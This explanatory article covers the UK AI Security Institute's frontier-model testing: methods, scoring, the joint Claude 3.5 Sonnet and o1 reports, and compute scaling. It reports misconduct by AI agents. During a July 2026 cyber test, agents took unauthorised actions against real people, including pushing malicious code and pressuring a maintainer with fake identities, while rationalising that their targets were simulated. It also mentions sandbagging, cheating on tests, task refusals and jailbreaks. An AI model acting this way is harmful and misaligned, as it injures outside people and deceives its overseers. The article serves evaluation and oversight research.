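# The UK AI Security Institute's published lessons from testing frontier AI models

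## The institute and how it tests AI models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, mainly by testing companies' most capable models. The government launched it on 2 November 2023, during the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025. The United States soon had an institute with the same name, so many documents use "UK AISI" for the British one. AISI was first part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, the Prime Minister divided DSIT's work among other departments in July 2026 and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office. AISI now describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of AI risks.

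AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government had started to build a few months earlier. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* presented the institute as the taskforce's permanent form. The state had very little expertise of its own at first; in June 2023 DSIT employed a single AI researcher, according to UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024).

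The founding paper, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gives the reasons for setting up the institute. Companies did most of the testing of their own advanced models, with no common standard, and nobody outside could verify the results. Some tests also need secret knowledge that only governments hold, for instance about weapons. The institute's stated aim was to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI. Besides testing models, it was to do safety research and pass information between companies, governments and the public.

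According to DSIT, the institute is not a regulator, does not declare any system "safe", and takes no responsibility for a company's decision to release a model.

### Voluntary access

Developers let AISI test their models voluntarily. At the Bletchley summit, 11 countries and the leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, agreed to collaborate on safety testing, but no British law required companies to hand anything over. In November 2024, AISI's director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, wrote in *Our First Year* that the government planned to put the institute on a statutory footing, which they hoped would give it more power and independence.

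Two years later, AISI still has no legal power to compel access to models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes it as dependent on the companies' goodwill. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the missing powers among the gaps in British AI policy. Access can also fail for reasons that neither AISI nor a developer controls. In October 2026 the White House reversed a decision to block British officials from testing advanced American models, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), which relied on reports in The Telegraph.

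UK AISI has nevertheless continued to test models under this arrangement, and it published a test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. But the developer decides which version of a model AISI can access before release, and for how long.

### Testing up to autumn 2024

AISI first set out its methods in February 2024, in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*. It named the harms it would look for: misuse in chemistry, biology and cyber-attacks; effects on society; and systems that act on their own. It would also test how well models resist attempts to get round their protections. It had too few staff to test every model, so it chose those it judged most likely to have harmful capabilities, based partly on how much computing power was used to train them. It kept the details of its tests confidential so that nobody could game them.

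In April 2024 the British and American governments signed an agreement for AISI to work with the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), part of the standards agency NIST, on testing, standards and research. US AISI's successor is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

In May, AISI made Inspect, the software in which it writes and runs its tests, free for anyone to use, as announced in the UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (10 May). Later that month, UK AISI's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* gave the first detailed test results. It covered five models that the public could already use, identified only by colour names, though AISI later gave the number as four. Several of these models answered chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with PhD-level training. None of the models that attempted the longest software tasks,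 which take a human expert hours, could finish one. By then AISI had also tested at least one model before its release, but it did not publish those results.

In September, *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, by two of the institute's staff, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, explained how the institute writes and marks its question-and-answer tests. By its first anniversary, the institute had tested 16 models.

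Three documents from late 2024 give the fullest picture of this early work. The first, *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, appeared under the institute's name on 24 October 2024. It describes AISI's methods and open problems. AISI offered it to start a discussion and said it was not making firm recommendations.

The other two are joint technical reports by AISI and US AISI on pre-deployment tests, which outsiders run before a model's public release. The first covers an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The institutes published it on 19 November 2024, four weeks after the model's release, with a summary titled *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. The second covers OpenAI's o1. The institutes' summary of it, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, is dated 18 December, 13 days after that model's release. Both developers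 received the findings before releasing their models.

In the joint testing, each institute ran its own tests, with different tasks. They published the results together, with each section under the name of the institute that had done the work, and helped each other with method and interpretation. The tests were meant to measure how much more each new model could do than similar models already on the market. Both reports include a warning against reading the results as a verdict on whether the model was fit for release.

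### Basic concepts

A capability test measures what a model can do, and a safeguard test measures how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are measures that make a model refuse harmful requests or that block its harmful answers. If the request is for instructions to make a dangerous toxin, a capability test checks whether the model can answer correctly, while a safeguard test checks whether it complies. In a safeguard test, the tester first asks plainly and then uses a "jailbreak", a trick for getting past the safeguards. One simple jailbreak tells the model to begin its reply with cheerful words of agreement.

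Safeguards can interfere with capability tests. A model that can answer a question but refuses to do so scores zero, the same as a model that can't answer it. Testers therefore want a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Its answer to a question about a toxin, for example, shows what someone could get out of the model if its safeguards failed.

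Many of the tests concern jobs that take more than one answer. A language model by itself only produces text, so testers surround it with software, a scaffold, that lets it use tools and take many steps towards a goal. The combination is an agent. In the report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe the loop:

1. The scaffold sends the model a prompt containing the task, a description of the available tools and a record of every step so far.
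2. The model replies, usually with some reasoning followed by a proposed action.
3. The scaffold turns the proposal into a command, runs it on an isolated virtual computer and adds the output to the record. Then the loop starts again, until the agent finishes or runs out of steps.

For example, a model given the task of getting a web server running might try to start the server, get an error about a missing file, list the folder's contents, and then create the file.

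Testers usually measure hacking skill with capture-the-flag tasks. The designer hides a "flag", typically a random string of characters, in a computer system, and the agent has to break in or work around some obstacle to find it. AISI's instructions are often short. In one sample prompt, AISI gives the address where the flag is hidden and asks whether the model can find it. Scoring is easy because the agent either submits the right string or does not. Many of these tasks come from public competitions, and their solutions may be in a model's training data, so AISI also has experts write private tasks.

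A low score can mean that the model is weak or that the test was poorly designed. Testers try to rule out the second possibility through elicitation, which means getting the model's best performance with better prompts, better tools or further training. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen found that the best approach differs from model to model. Some improve a lot when the prompt includes a few worked examples, while others are sensitive to "temperature", the setting that controls how random the output is. They also point out that elicitation can go too far, since any model will score 100% if the prompt contains the correct answer. To avoid inflating scores, they tune their methods on one set of questions and take the score from another.

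For written tests, AISI prefers open-ended questions to multiple choice, because a model can sometimes pick the right option by eliminating the wrong ones. Answers are between 100 and 400 words long, and there are too many for experts to read them all. So most are marked by an autograder, a language model that scores another model's answers against a rubric. For example, if the rubric requires at least two of five named items, an answer with only one does not count as fully correct.

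An autograder makes mistakes, so AISI compares its marks with those of human experts, typically on 50 answers per question set when it tests a new system. In the tests of April 2024, whose results AISI published that May, the autograder rarely (less than 1% of the time) passed an answer that experts had marked wrong. It did worse on partial credit. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the autograder and experts scored 0.52, against 0.8 among the experts themselves. That is good enough to identify a model that plainly knows the material, but less good for separating two models whose answers are mostly half right. AISI said it had since improved the grader.

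AISI runs uplift studies to find out whether a real person would get further with the model than without it, which the other tests don't show. These studies resemble medical trials. Suppose 40 novices attempt a harmless laboratory exercise, 20 with an AI model and 20 with only a search engine. If 12 in the first group succeed and 7 in the second, the uplift is 25 percentage points. The search engine comparison matters because a model that only repeats what anyone can look up adds little danger.

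### Reading a score

For many agent tasks, the institutes give the model several attempts and report Pass@N, the share of tasks it solves at least once in N attempts. This suits tasks where success is easy to check and a single success is enough, such as hacking into a system.

If a model attempts each of 14 tasks ten times and solves 5 of them at least once, its Pass@10 is 5/14, or 36%. This doesn't measure how reliable the model is. Its average success rate on a single attempt (Pass@1) would also be 36% if it solved those five tasks on every attempt, but less than 4% (5 successes in 140 attempts) if it solved each of them only once.

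Fourteen tasks are also a small sample. Another 14 of the same general kind might have suited the model better or worse, and the standard error estimates how far the average might move for that reason. In the o1 report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) calculate it by taking the standard deviation of the scores across the N tasks and dividing by the square root of N − 1. Here each task scores 1 if the model ever solved it and 0 if not, so:

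- the average is 5/14 = 0.357
- the standard deviation is √(0.357 × 0.643) = 0.479
- the standard error is 0.479/√13 = 0.133, or about 13 percentage points.

The Claude report divides by the square root of N instead, which also gives a standard error of about 13 points. An error bar of one standard error in each direction runs from 23% to 49%.

Solving one more task would raise the score to 6/14, or 43%. This 7-point rise is roughly half the standard error. So if one model scores 36% on such a set and another scores 43%, the second has solved just one more task. Because both models face the same tasks, a direct comparison is somewhat more precise than their separate error bars suggest, but a gap that small is still weak evidence that one is better. Halving the standard error would take about 53 tasks in total.

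The standard error also leaves out errors that affect every task in the same way. The o1 report cautions that its error bars do not reflect how the results might change with a different agent design. If a scaffold keeps mishandling a model's commands, the score can be far too low even when the error bar is narrow.

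## The institute's own account of its testing practice

In its October 2024 post, UK AISI wrote that the science was too young for outside tests to certify with confidence that a system is safe. A tester can show that a model did something dangerous, but if the model fails to do it, the tester may not have found the right prompt or tool.

AISI still saw outside tests as useful because they let someone without a commercial interest check a company's claims and choose which risks to examine. They also give the developer specific things to fix, such as a jailbreak that worked or an area where the model complies with plainly harmful requests. Governments can use repeated tests to track how fast capabilities and safeguards are changing, and AISI expected the science of testing to advance faster with more groups working on it.

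A test result can also go out of date. AISI was testing models before and after release, but thought it would be better to test whenever the risk might have risen. That could happen during training, when a model first beats the previous best, or after release, when the developer adds web search or lets customers fine-tune the model. It could also happen without any change by the developer, if outsiders publish a better scaffold or a new way around the safeguards.

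### From a risk to a test result

AISI wanted its tests to follow from a risk model, an account of how a model's abilities could lead to real harm. The risk model should identify capability thresholds, which are specific abilities that point to a severe risk and should trigger some action to reduce it. Testers would then define in advance which results count as crossing each threshold.

Suppose the worry is criminals with little hacking skill, who can exploit a single weakness but can't string together the steps that lead from one computer to the rest of a company's network. The threshold might be that a model can carry out the whole sequence without expert help. The testers build a simulated network and decide, before they see any results, that one complete success in ten attempts counts as meeting the threshold. Deciding this in advance prevents anyone from later dismissing a single success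 as a fluke.

A test also has to resemble the harm it is meant to measure. Prompts written by an expert are a poor guide to what a novice would get from a model, so UK AISI suggested taking prompts from recorded sessions with inexperienced users. It had found that performance varied greatly between areas of cyber security, so a low score in one area was not enough to judge how much a model could help in others. Because testing directly for large-scale harm would be dangerous, testers may need a safer stand-in task and evidence from domain experts that it is a good substitute.

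In October 2024 much of this was still a plan. AISI had begun to identify thresholds, but the post does not name any. AISI's risk models already guided which tests it wrote and how it interpreted the results. Test scores show what a model can do, but according to the post, nobody can use them to assess risk without detailed risk models.

### Three tiers

Time before a release is short, so AISI was piloting a system in which quick tests decide whether slower ones are needed.

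| Tier | Methods | When it applies | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, light | Automated tests | A quick search for possible concerns in many areas | A few days, or 1–2 weeks with checking and reporting |
| 2, standard | Elicitation tailored to the model, new attacks on its safeguards, some expert red-teaming | Tier 1 suggests a relevant increase over earlier models in a worrying area | 1–2 weeks |
| 3, elevated | Full expert red-teaming, sometimes an uplift study | A large jump in capability, or worrying findings in Tier 2 | Several weeks |

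In red-teaming, experts interact with a model to find out what it can do and how well its safeguards hold. In some sessions, they work through the defined steps of a scenario, such as a particular crime. In others, they start from a broad goal like "make a lot of money" and explore how far the model can get. Red-teaming is closer to real use than an automated test, but it takes a lot of experts' time, so it covers fewer areas and AISI usually tried each scenario only once. A single try doesn't show how much the outcome would vary.

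Testing a model in all three tiers in turn would take a month or more. AISI called the tiers a work in progress and its "ideal end state".

The system depends on the quicker Tier 1 tests flagging the models that need closer testing, and UK AISI listed this as an open scientific question. AISI itself describes Tier 1 as having low accuracy, and it gives little confidence that testers have found the most a model can do. For example, a model might do no better than its predecessor with standard prompts, but far better with a tool that Tier 2 testers would have built for it. Tier 1 would show nothing unusual, so nobody would build the tool. Tier 1 can also flag a model unnecessarily if the threshold is set below the level of capability that would be worrying, and AISI then spends weeks on a model that needed only days.

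Models that Tier 1 wrongly clears are harder to count than false alarms, because they don't go on to the next tier, where the error could be found. To measure these misses, AISI would have to occasionally run the later, more resource-intensive tests on models that raised no concern in Tier 1. AISI also warns in the post against drawing strong claims from automated tests alone, so an all-clear from Tier 1 is weak evidence. In September 2024, AISI wrote that a full assessment would always combine question sets with other methods, such as longer tasks or controlled trials.

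### Rules for sound tests

To interpret a model's score, AISI compared it with the scores of people, either experts or non-experts depending on the risk, and of other leading models. A human baseline will be higher if the participants have internet access, plenty of time and a reason to try hard. The difficulty in comparing models is deciding how much effort to put into each. If testers spend a week tuning prompts for a new model and an afternoon on an old one, part of the gap between the models' scores comes from the difference in tuning.

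AISI keeps the tasks it uses for tuning separate from the ones it scores. It also requires the experts who write a rubric to specify which parts of an answer are essential and which alternatives are acceptable. AISI then adjusts the autograder's instructions over several rounds until the autograder applies the rubric properly.

AISI also wanted tests to give some warning before a model crosses a threshold. For example, if a hacking task has eight stages but is scored only on whether the agent finishes, a model that completes two stages and a successor that completes six both score zero. If a third model then completes the task, the ability seems to have appeared suddenly. Partial credit for each stage would have shown the earlier progress and where each model got stuck.

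The last rule concerns what happens before access begins. Under time pressure, testers are more likely to make mistakes and have less chance to catch them. UK AISI therefore described a process that "amounts to 'preregistration'", the practice of fixing the plan of a study before collecting the data. Staff document the experiments and a draft of the results report, and get both reviewed and approved, before they start setting up the new model. The plan includes:

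- the background and the risk model
- the tasks, baselines, scoring and analysis
- the rules for elicitation once access starts
- the general form of the results, including the headline statements to expect.

AISI leaves the final prompts, tool set-up and model settings out of its plans, because testers can only work those out once they have access to the model. This is reasonable, but it leaves open the choices that can change a score most. AISI's version also differs from preregistration in medicine, where researchers file the plan in a public register and anyone can later compare it with the published paper. AISI sends its plans to its research directors and external advisers. That may well improve the tests, but outside readers can't check whether the analysis changed after the results came in.

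### Elicitation and marking

AISI acknowledged in the post that its elicitation still had "a long way to go" before it could claim to be getting close to what a well-motivated attacker could get from a model, even though it had used better prompts, different model settings, fine-tuning, jailbreaks and scaffolds. Its scores from this period are therefore better read as a lower bound on what a model could do. AISI also said that someone might in future manipulate a model to fail particular tests, in which case even good elicitation of the usual kind could miss an ability.

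According to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, the institute followed this up in July 2025 with *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, which aimed to calibrate risk assessments through more rigorous elicitation. A shared protocol should help most with comparing two scores, which is easier if the testers put the same kind of effort into both. In December 2025 AISI published a trial of ten methods for detecting "sandbagging", when a model deliberately does worse than it can. AISI's 2026 work gave more reasons for caution about scores. Raising the limit on computing power changed the capability AISI measured, and AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber capability tests.

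The autograder agreement score that AISI reported in 2024 does not show whether the autograder is too generous or too strict, or with which answers. AISI's *LLM judges on trial* (July 2025) mentions studies in which autograders gave higher marks to longer answers, to certain styles or keywords, and to models from their own family.

The paper behind that post, by Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), *Skewed Score*, proposes a way to measure such biases while running the test itself. The method is a generalised linear model, which treats each mark as the result of several factors added together. A simple version for pass/fail marks could look like this:

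log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁G + β₂F

p is the probability that an answer passes. G is 1 if an autograder marks the answer and 0 if a human expert does. F is 1 if the autograder belongs to the same family as the model it is marking, and 0 otherwise. The logarithm on the left keeps p between 0 and 1 for any value of the sum on the right.

If β₀ = 0, β₁ = 0.4 and β₂ = 0.45 (invented numbers), experts pass 50% of the answers, an autograder from another family passes 60% of the same answers, and one from the same family passes 70%. Without the β terms, a tester might attribute the 20-point difference between the experts and the same-family autograder to the model's ability. Testers can correct for the bias by estimating these terms, which requires some answers that both humans and autograders have marked, and autograders from more than one family.

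The method is also Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each β, with their probabilities, rather than the single best estimate that simpler methods give. If experts have marked only 50 answers, AISI's usual number for a new question set, the range may be wide enough to include zero bias. The testers then know they need more human marking before they rely on the autograder for a close comparison.

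### What AISI asked of developers

Much of this depends on what developers let the testers do, and UK AISI ended its post by asking for what it needed. These requests don't show whether developers met them.

The institute asked for a helpful-only model as well as the version the public would get. It also wanted to switch safeguards on and off, to find out which ones are effective, and to fine-tune the model through the developer's interface, to see what a determined user could add with some extra training.

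AISI also wanted regular technical discussions, before and during testing, with the people at the company who knew most about evaluating the model. They could tell AISI which elicitation methods worked, which safeguards the company planned for the release, and what its own tests had found. If AISI's score on a similar test was far below the company's, that would suggest a problem with AISI's set-up.

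AISI needed enough time to test a model, check the results and report back before the release. One option was to do most of the work on a "proxy", an earlier model similar to the one the company would release. This would relieve the time pressure, but AISI did not yet know how to define "similar" or how to check that results carried over. A late round of training could change the very properties AISI had tested.

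Finally, AISI asked developers to guarantee that they would not log its tests. A company that keeps the questions could train on them, even by accident, which would make later scores much less meaningful. But the company also has reason to want details, because it can't easily trust or act on a finding without knowing how the testers got it. AISI was still working out how much to share, and how to tell a developer about a finding that might bear on national security.

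### Security and the 2026 incident

The 2024 post treats security mainly as protecting information. AISI held companies' unreleased models and details of how to misuse them, so it hired people to try to break into its systems, limited access to named groups of staff, and used code names for each company and each test. AISI recognised that its work might produce systems more dangerous than the originals, and that these would need protection too. The post does not discuss what an agent under test might do to people outside.

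AISI relied on code names, but some of its later work showed that an agent could itself be a security problem. In April 2026, according to UK AISI, an agent in an isolated test environment worked out the institute's name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research, despite countermeasures.

A much more serious case came in July. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August 2026, describes a hacking exercise on simulated networks in which AISI ran seven models 122 times in total. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases this had depended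 on people being alert because there was no technical barrier.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. That rate for Mythos 5 is a poor estimate of how often it would behave this way elsewhere, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort and some later agents found and used accounts and material that an earlier agent had left behind.

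AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, to find out the most that the models could do. The agents did not break out of their test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts this deliberate access with three incidents that the company had reported on 30 July, in which its models reached the internet because another organisation's test environment was misconfigured.

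Both choices follow from the 2024 post, in which AISI gave internet access as an example of a scaffold that strengthens a model and asked developers for the ability to turn safeguards off. A test is more dangerous to run when it comes closer to what a real attacker could do. AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and admitted that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

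UK AISI listed other faults of its own. An error in some prompts led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could not solve the task without going beyond its scope. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because this had not seemed necessary with models trained to behave well. It also had no monitoring designed to follow the test as it ran. The unauthorised actions began on 25 July. General security monitoring triggered an alert on 28 July, and staff stopped everything within an hour. The faulty prompts explain only part of what happened, because in some runs the agents took unauthorised actions even though they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

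AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and promised tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring and a review of how it designs tests. In August it also said that it intended to have METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, review the incident. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reported that the institute had made the promised changes, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of its testing. AISI described this as the first phase of the work.

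The incident report left open whether the agents knew that their targets were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* by recreating the test in simulation. In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 often concluded on invalid grounds that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar behaviour, though less prominently.

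This finding makes "the model thought it was only a test" a weak excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The finding also makes monitoring harder, because a monitor that reads the reasoning may accept the bad justification. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), published with the study on 23 October, makes the test environment responsible for preventing harm, whether or not the model behaves as expected. AISI was already testing for this behaviour by then. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks of this type in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

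In its 2024 post, AISI described a process of writing, reviewing and approving each test before the model arrived, and gave good reasons for it. Less than two years later, the faulty prompts still reached the agents. Staff may have skipped the checks, or done them and missed the errors. The post explains what AISI intended and why, but readers would need the record of a particular test to know whether staff followed the process.

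## The joint US–UK tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

AISI and US AISI followed much the same procedure for both models. During a short period of access before release, staff ran early versions of their tests on development tasks, which did not count towards the score. They checked the results for faults that might be limiting the model's performance and fixed the prompts and tools. Then they ran the full set of tests and reviewed the results.

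Both tests still had faults after the full run. In their report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI describe severe errors that AISI noticed only after the full run of its cyber tasks. A tool for running Python code kept timing out, and the prompt did not state the name of the target computer. AISI corrected both errors and also gave credit for flags that the agent had found but submitted in the wrong format. These late changes were fair to the model, but they weakened the separation between tuning and scoring that AISI had set out in its October post. With o1, staff went back to the development tasks to reduce the remaining faults and then ran the full set again.

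Both tests covered biology, cyber, and software and AI development. The institutes assessed safeguards only for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024 ("Sonnet" below). They also ran several public models on the same tasks for comparison, including GPT-4o, o1-preview (an earlier version of o1) and the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet ("the older Sonnet").

### Tasks and scores

AISI's cyber test had 47 capture-the-flag tasks, 32 written privately by experts and 15 taken from a public competition. Reviewers rated each task by the skill a person would need to solve it. A "technical non-expert" might be a software engineer with little or no security knowledge, an "apprentice" has one to three years of professional security experience, and practitioners and experts have more.

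US AISI used Cybench, a public set of 40 tasks from professional-level hacking competitions. The first human team to solve a task had taken from two minutes to almost 25 hours, depending on the task. In both reports, no model solved a task that had taken the first team more than 75 minutes.

AISI's software tasks included building a small web service and repairing faulty servers. US AISI took its machine-learning problems from a public set called MLAgentBench. In one, the agent has to train a program to identify sea life in underwater photographs. US AISI scored each problem on a scale where 0% was the starting solution and 100% was the best human result.

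The table gives Pass@10 for the cyber tasks, the average success rate on a single attempt for the software tasks, and the average score for the machine-learning problems. Sonnet appears twice because the institutes used it as a comparison model when they tested o1.

| Test | Sonnet (November report) | Sonnet (December report) | o1 (December report) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI cyber, non-expert level | 90% | 90% | 79% |
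| AISI cyber, apprentice level | 36% | 46% | 36% or 46% |
| US AISI cyber (Cybench) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% |
| AISI software engineering | 66% | 67% | 50% |
| US AISI machine learning | 57% | 49% | 48% |

o1's apprentice score is uncertain because the report contradicts itself. US AISI and UK AISI give it as 46% in their summary of the cyber results and as 36% in the body. On the web page announcing the results, US AISI and UK AISI also use 36%. But the body refers to 13 apprentice tasks, and no whole number of tasks out of 13 comes to 36%: four would be 31% and five would be 38%. The same figure appears as o1's apprentice score in one skill, finding vulnerabilities, so someone may have copied it into the wrong place. In practice little depends on this, since 38% and 46% are one task apart.

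The two institutes' cyber tests ranked the models differently. Sonnet did better than o1 on AISI's non-expert tasks, though within the margin of error. On Cybench, o1 solved 18 tasks and Sonnet 14. Each of these scores has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, but because o1 solved every task that Sonnet did, a task-by-task comparison gives the 10-point gap between them a standard error of only about 5 points. That is moderate evidence of a real lead on this set of tasks. o1's 18 tasks include three in cryptography that no other model solved, and o1 solved one of these in all ten attempts.

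AISI also had a person give Sonnet hints or corrections on three cyber tasks it had failed, to see how much help it needed. In one, Sonnet found two of the three weaknesses it needed but could not exploit the third, even with hints. In another, it failed to write a working attack even when AISI gave it the right strategy and part of the code. In the third, it made a correct plan but could not carry it out. Three tasks is a small sample, but the results make it less likely that a poor scaffold was the only thing limiting Sonnet's performance.

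In biology, US AISI compared the models with PhD-level experts on multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research from LAB-Bench, a public question set. UK AISI did not publish its own biology results. Sonnet scored below the experts in three of five categories, about level with them on reading data tables, and slightly above them on DNA and protein sequences when it could run code. o1 matched the experts only on tables and, when US AISI took the model's most frequent answer from 20 tries, on cloning problems.

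US AISI also removed the answer options from some of the sequence questions, and most scores fell. This fits AISI's view that multiple-choice questions can overstate a model's ability. But strict marking may explain part of the fall, because many of o1's wrong answers were off by one, such as 380 where the answer key had 379.

Known attacks still worked on Sonnet in the safeguard tests. US AISI and UK AISI described this in their summary as consistent with earlier research on other models.

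### Testing Sonnet twice

The December report gives new scores for Sonnet on many of the tasks from the November report, so the two sets of scores can be compared, though the institutes probably did not plan this check.

Sonnet's apprentice score rose from 36% of 14 tasks to 46% of 13, or from five solved tasks to six. The whole set still had 47 tasks, so reviewers may have moved one to another difficulty level. The standard error of about 13 points, which is larger than the rise, describes how much the score might vary with different tasks, but the tasks here were nearly the same. Luck across the ten attempts, the new task list or changes to the agent could each have produced the difference.

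The machine-learning scores changed more. Eight tasks appear in both reports' tables of results. Averaging those eight rows gives:

| Model | November report | December report |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | 58% | 49% |
| Older Sonnet | 44% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 24% |

The institutes tested a pre-release version of Sonnet the first time, so the model might have changed slightly between tests. A model change can't explain the differences in the other two rows, because both reports list the same public versions of the older Sonnet and GPT-4o. On one task, speeding up a language model, the older Sonnet's score dropped from 47% to 3%.

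US AISI changed the agent settings between the November and December reports. In November, an agent had five attempts at each task, with up to 60 messages per attempt. A single command could run for ten minutes, so an attempt could in theory last ten hours, though most ended within four. In December, an agent had ten attempts and up to 100 messages, but its tools could run for only two hours in total. The shorter limit may explain the lower scores, because training a machine-learning model takes time. US AISI did not report an experiment to confirm this.

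Under the December settings, Sonnet scored 49% on these tasks and o1 scored 48%. Sonnet's published score from November was 57%, and comparing that with o1's December score would make Sonnet look clearly better. The settings seem to have mattered more than the choice between the two models, and the institutes had acknowledged that their error bars leave out the effect of agent design.

### The limits the institutes admitted

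The institutes called their findings preliminary and wrote that their comparisons "cannot provide a reliable comparison of capabilities". Most of the problems they listed would make a model look weaker than it was. They had access to the models for only a short time, and they expected users to find better ways of working with them after release. On the cyber tasks, AISI tried only one type of agent and did not adapt it to particular tasks. Both institutes also spent far less on each task than paying a person to do it would have cost, so a user willing to spend more might have got further.

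The scores for o1 are especially hard to interpret. The version the institutes received had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, and their fixes only partly solved these problems. AISI had also checked its software agent on Sonnet and GPT-4o during development, and changed it only to remove serious errors.

The results on one group of AISI's tasks suggest how much this may have mattered. In these tasks, the agent has to give a correct answer using tools that may be faulty. o1 succeeded in 24% of its attempts, compared with 73% for o1-preview. It seems unlikely that the newer model had become so much worse at reasoning, especially since o1 beat every other model on questions that required browsing the web. AISI wrote that it could not assess the ceiling of o1's cyber capabilities.

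AISI also had few hard cyber tasks. Most of its cyber tasks were at the two lowest skill levels, only two required expert skill, and none required the skill of a state-backed group. Some kinds of attack, such as tricking people into giving up access, were missing. The tests could therefore show that a model had passed beginner level, but not how capable a much stronger model was.

Some recorded failures may not have been the models' fault. In the software tests of Sonnet, AISI did not run some tasks the planned number of times, and it may have labelled technical problems as failures by the agent. For both models, it left some transcripts of the software tasks unread, including those of longer tasks, which take a person one to four hours. A good solution with a small formatting error could have counted as a failure without anyone noticing.

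Contamination, where a model has already seen test tasks in training, would raise scores. AISI compared Sonnet's results on public and private cyber tasks and found slightly lower scores on the private ones. That could be a sign of contamination, but there were few tasks, the public and private sets contained different kinds of tasks, and the reviewers who rated difficulty were not blinded. AISI called the comparison "highly uncertain".

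AISI later analysed transcripts of 6,390 attempts by nine anonymous models at 71 cyber tasks, and published the results in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (October 2025). One model refused to take part in at least 30% of its attempts, usually by submitting an apology in place of the flag. The pass rate didn't distinguish these refusals from genuine failures. AISI concluded that it couldn't tell whether the model was able to solve those tasks.

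### More computing power, higher scores

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) reports that models' average success on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50% in late 2025. By mid-2026, models had completed a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI has also added tasks to its cyber suite, which had 95 by the time it tested GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

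In 2024, halving the limit on Cybench from 100 messages to 50 lowered Sonnet's success rate by less than 1%, which gave US AISI some reason to think that longer attempts would add little. But o1 kept solving tasks at message counts where the other models had levelled off.

For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), the institute and the security company Irregular gave agents much higher limits. AISI allowed 50 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the limit added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. An attempt with the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so tests with a low limit can miss abilities that even a poorly funded attacker could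 afford to use.

A higher limit doesn't help much if scores have already levelled off. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, checked this by comparing the score at the limit with the score at half the limit:

g = (y(limit) − y(limit/2)) / log₁₀ 2

Here y is the success rate in per cent, and g is the gain in percentage points for each tenfold increase in tokens. In an invented example, a model that scores 60% at 25 million tokens and 62% at 50 million has a g of 2/0.301, or about 6.6 points. The researchers treated a g below 1 as levelling off. On AISI's cyber tasks, all ten models they studied were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even the scores at 50 million are lower bounds.

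When McFadyen and colleagues exceeded testers' usual limits, scores rose by about 12 points on a set of very hard mathematics problems and on expert-level questions from many fields. The average gain was only 0.3 points on medical questions and on one set of programming tasks.

The token limit also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) measured cyber tasks by how long a human would need to do them, and estimated the longest task a model could complete with an 80% chance of success. For the best models, this was about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Among models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. No model completed the 20-hour simulated attack with a limit below 30 million tokens.

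These numbers can't be used to correct the 2024 scores, because older models gained less from extra tokens. But a token limit that was adequate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet would hide much more of what a 2026 model can do, so testers who keep the same limit from year to year will underestimate the newest models most.

### Cheating

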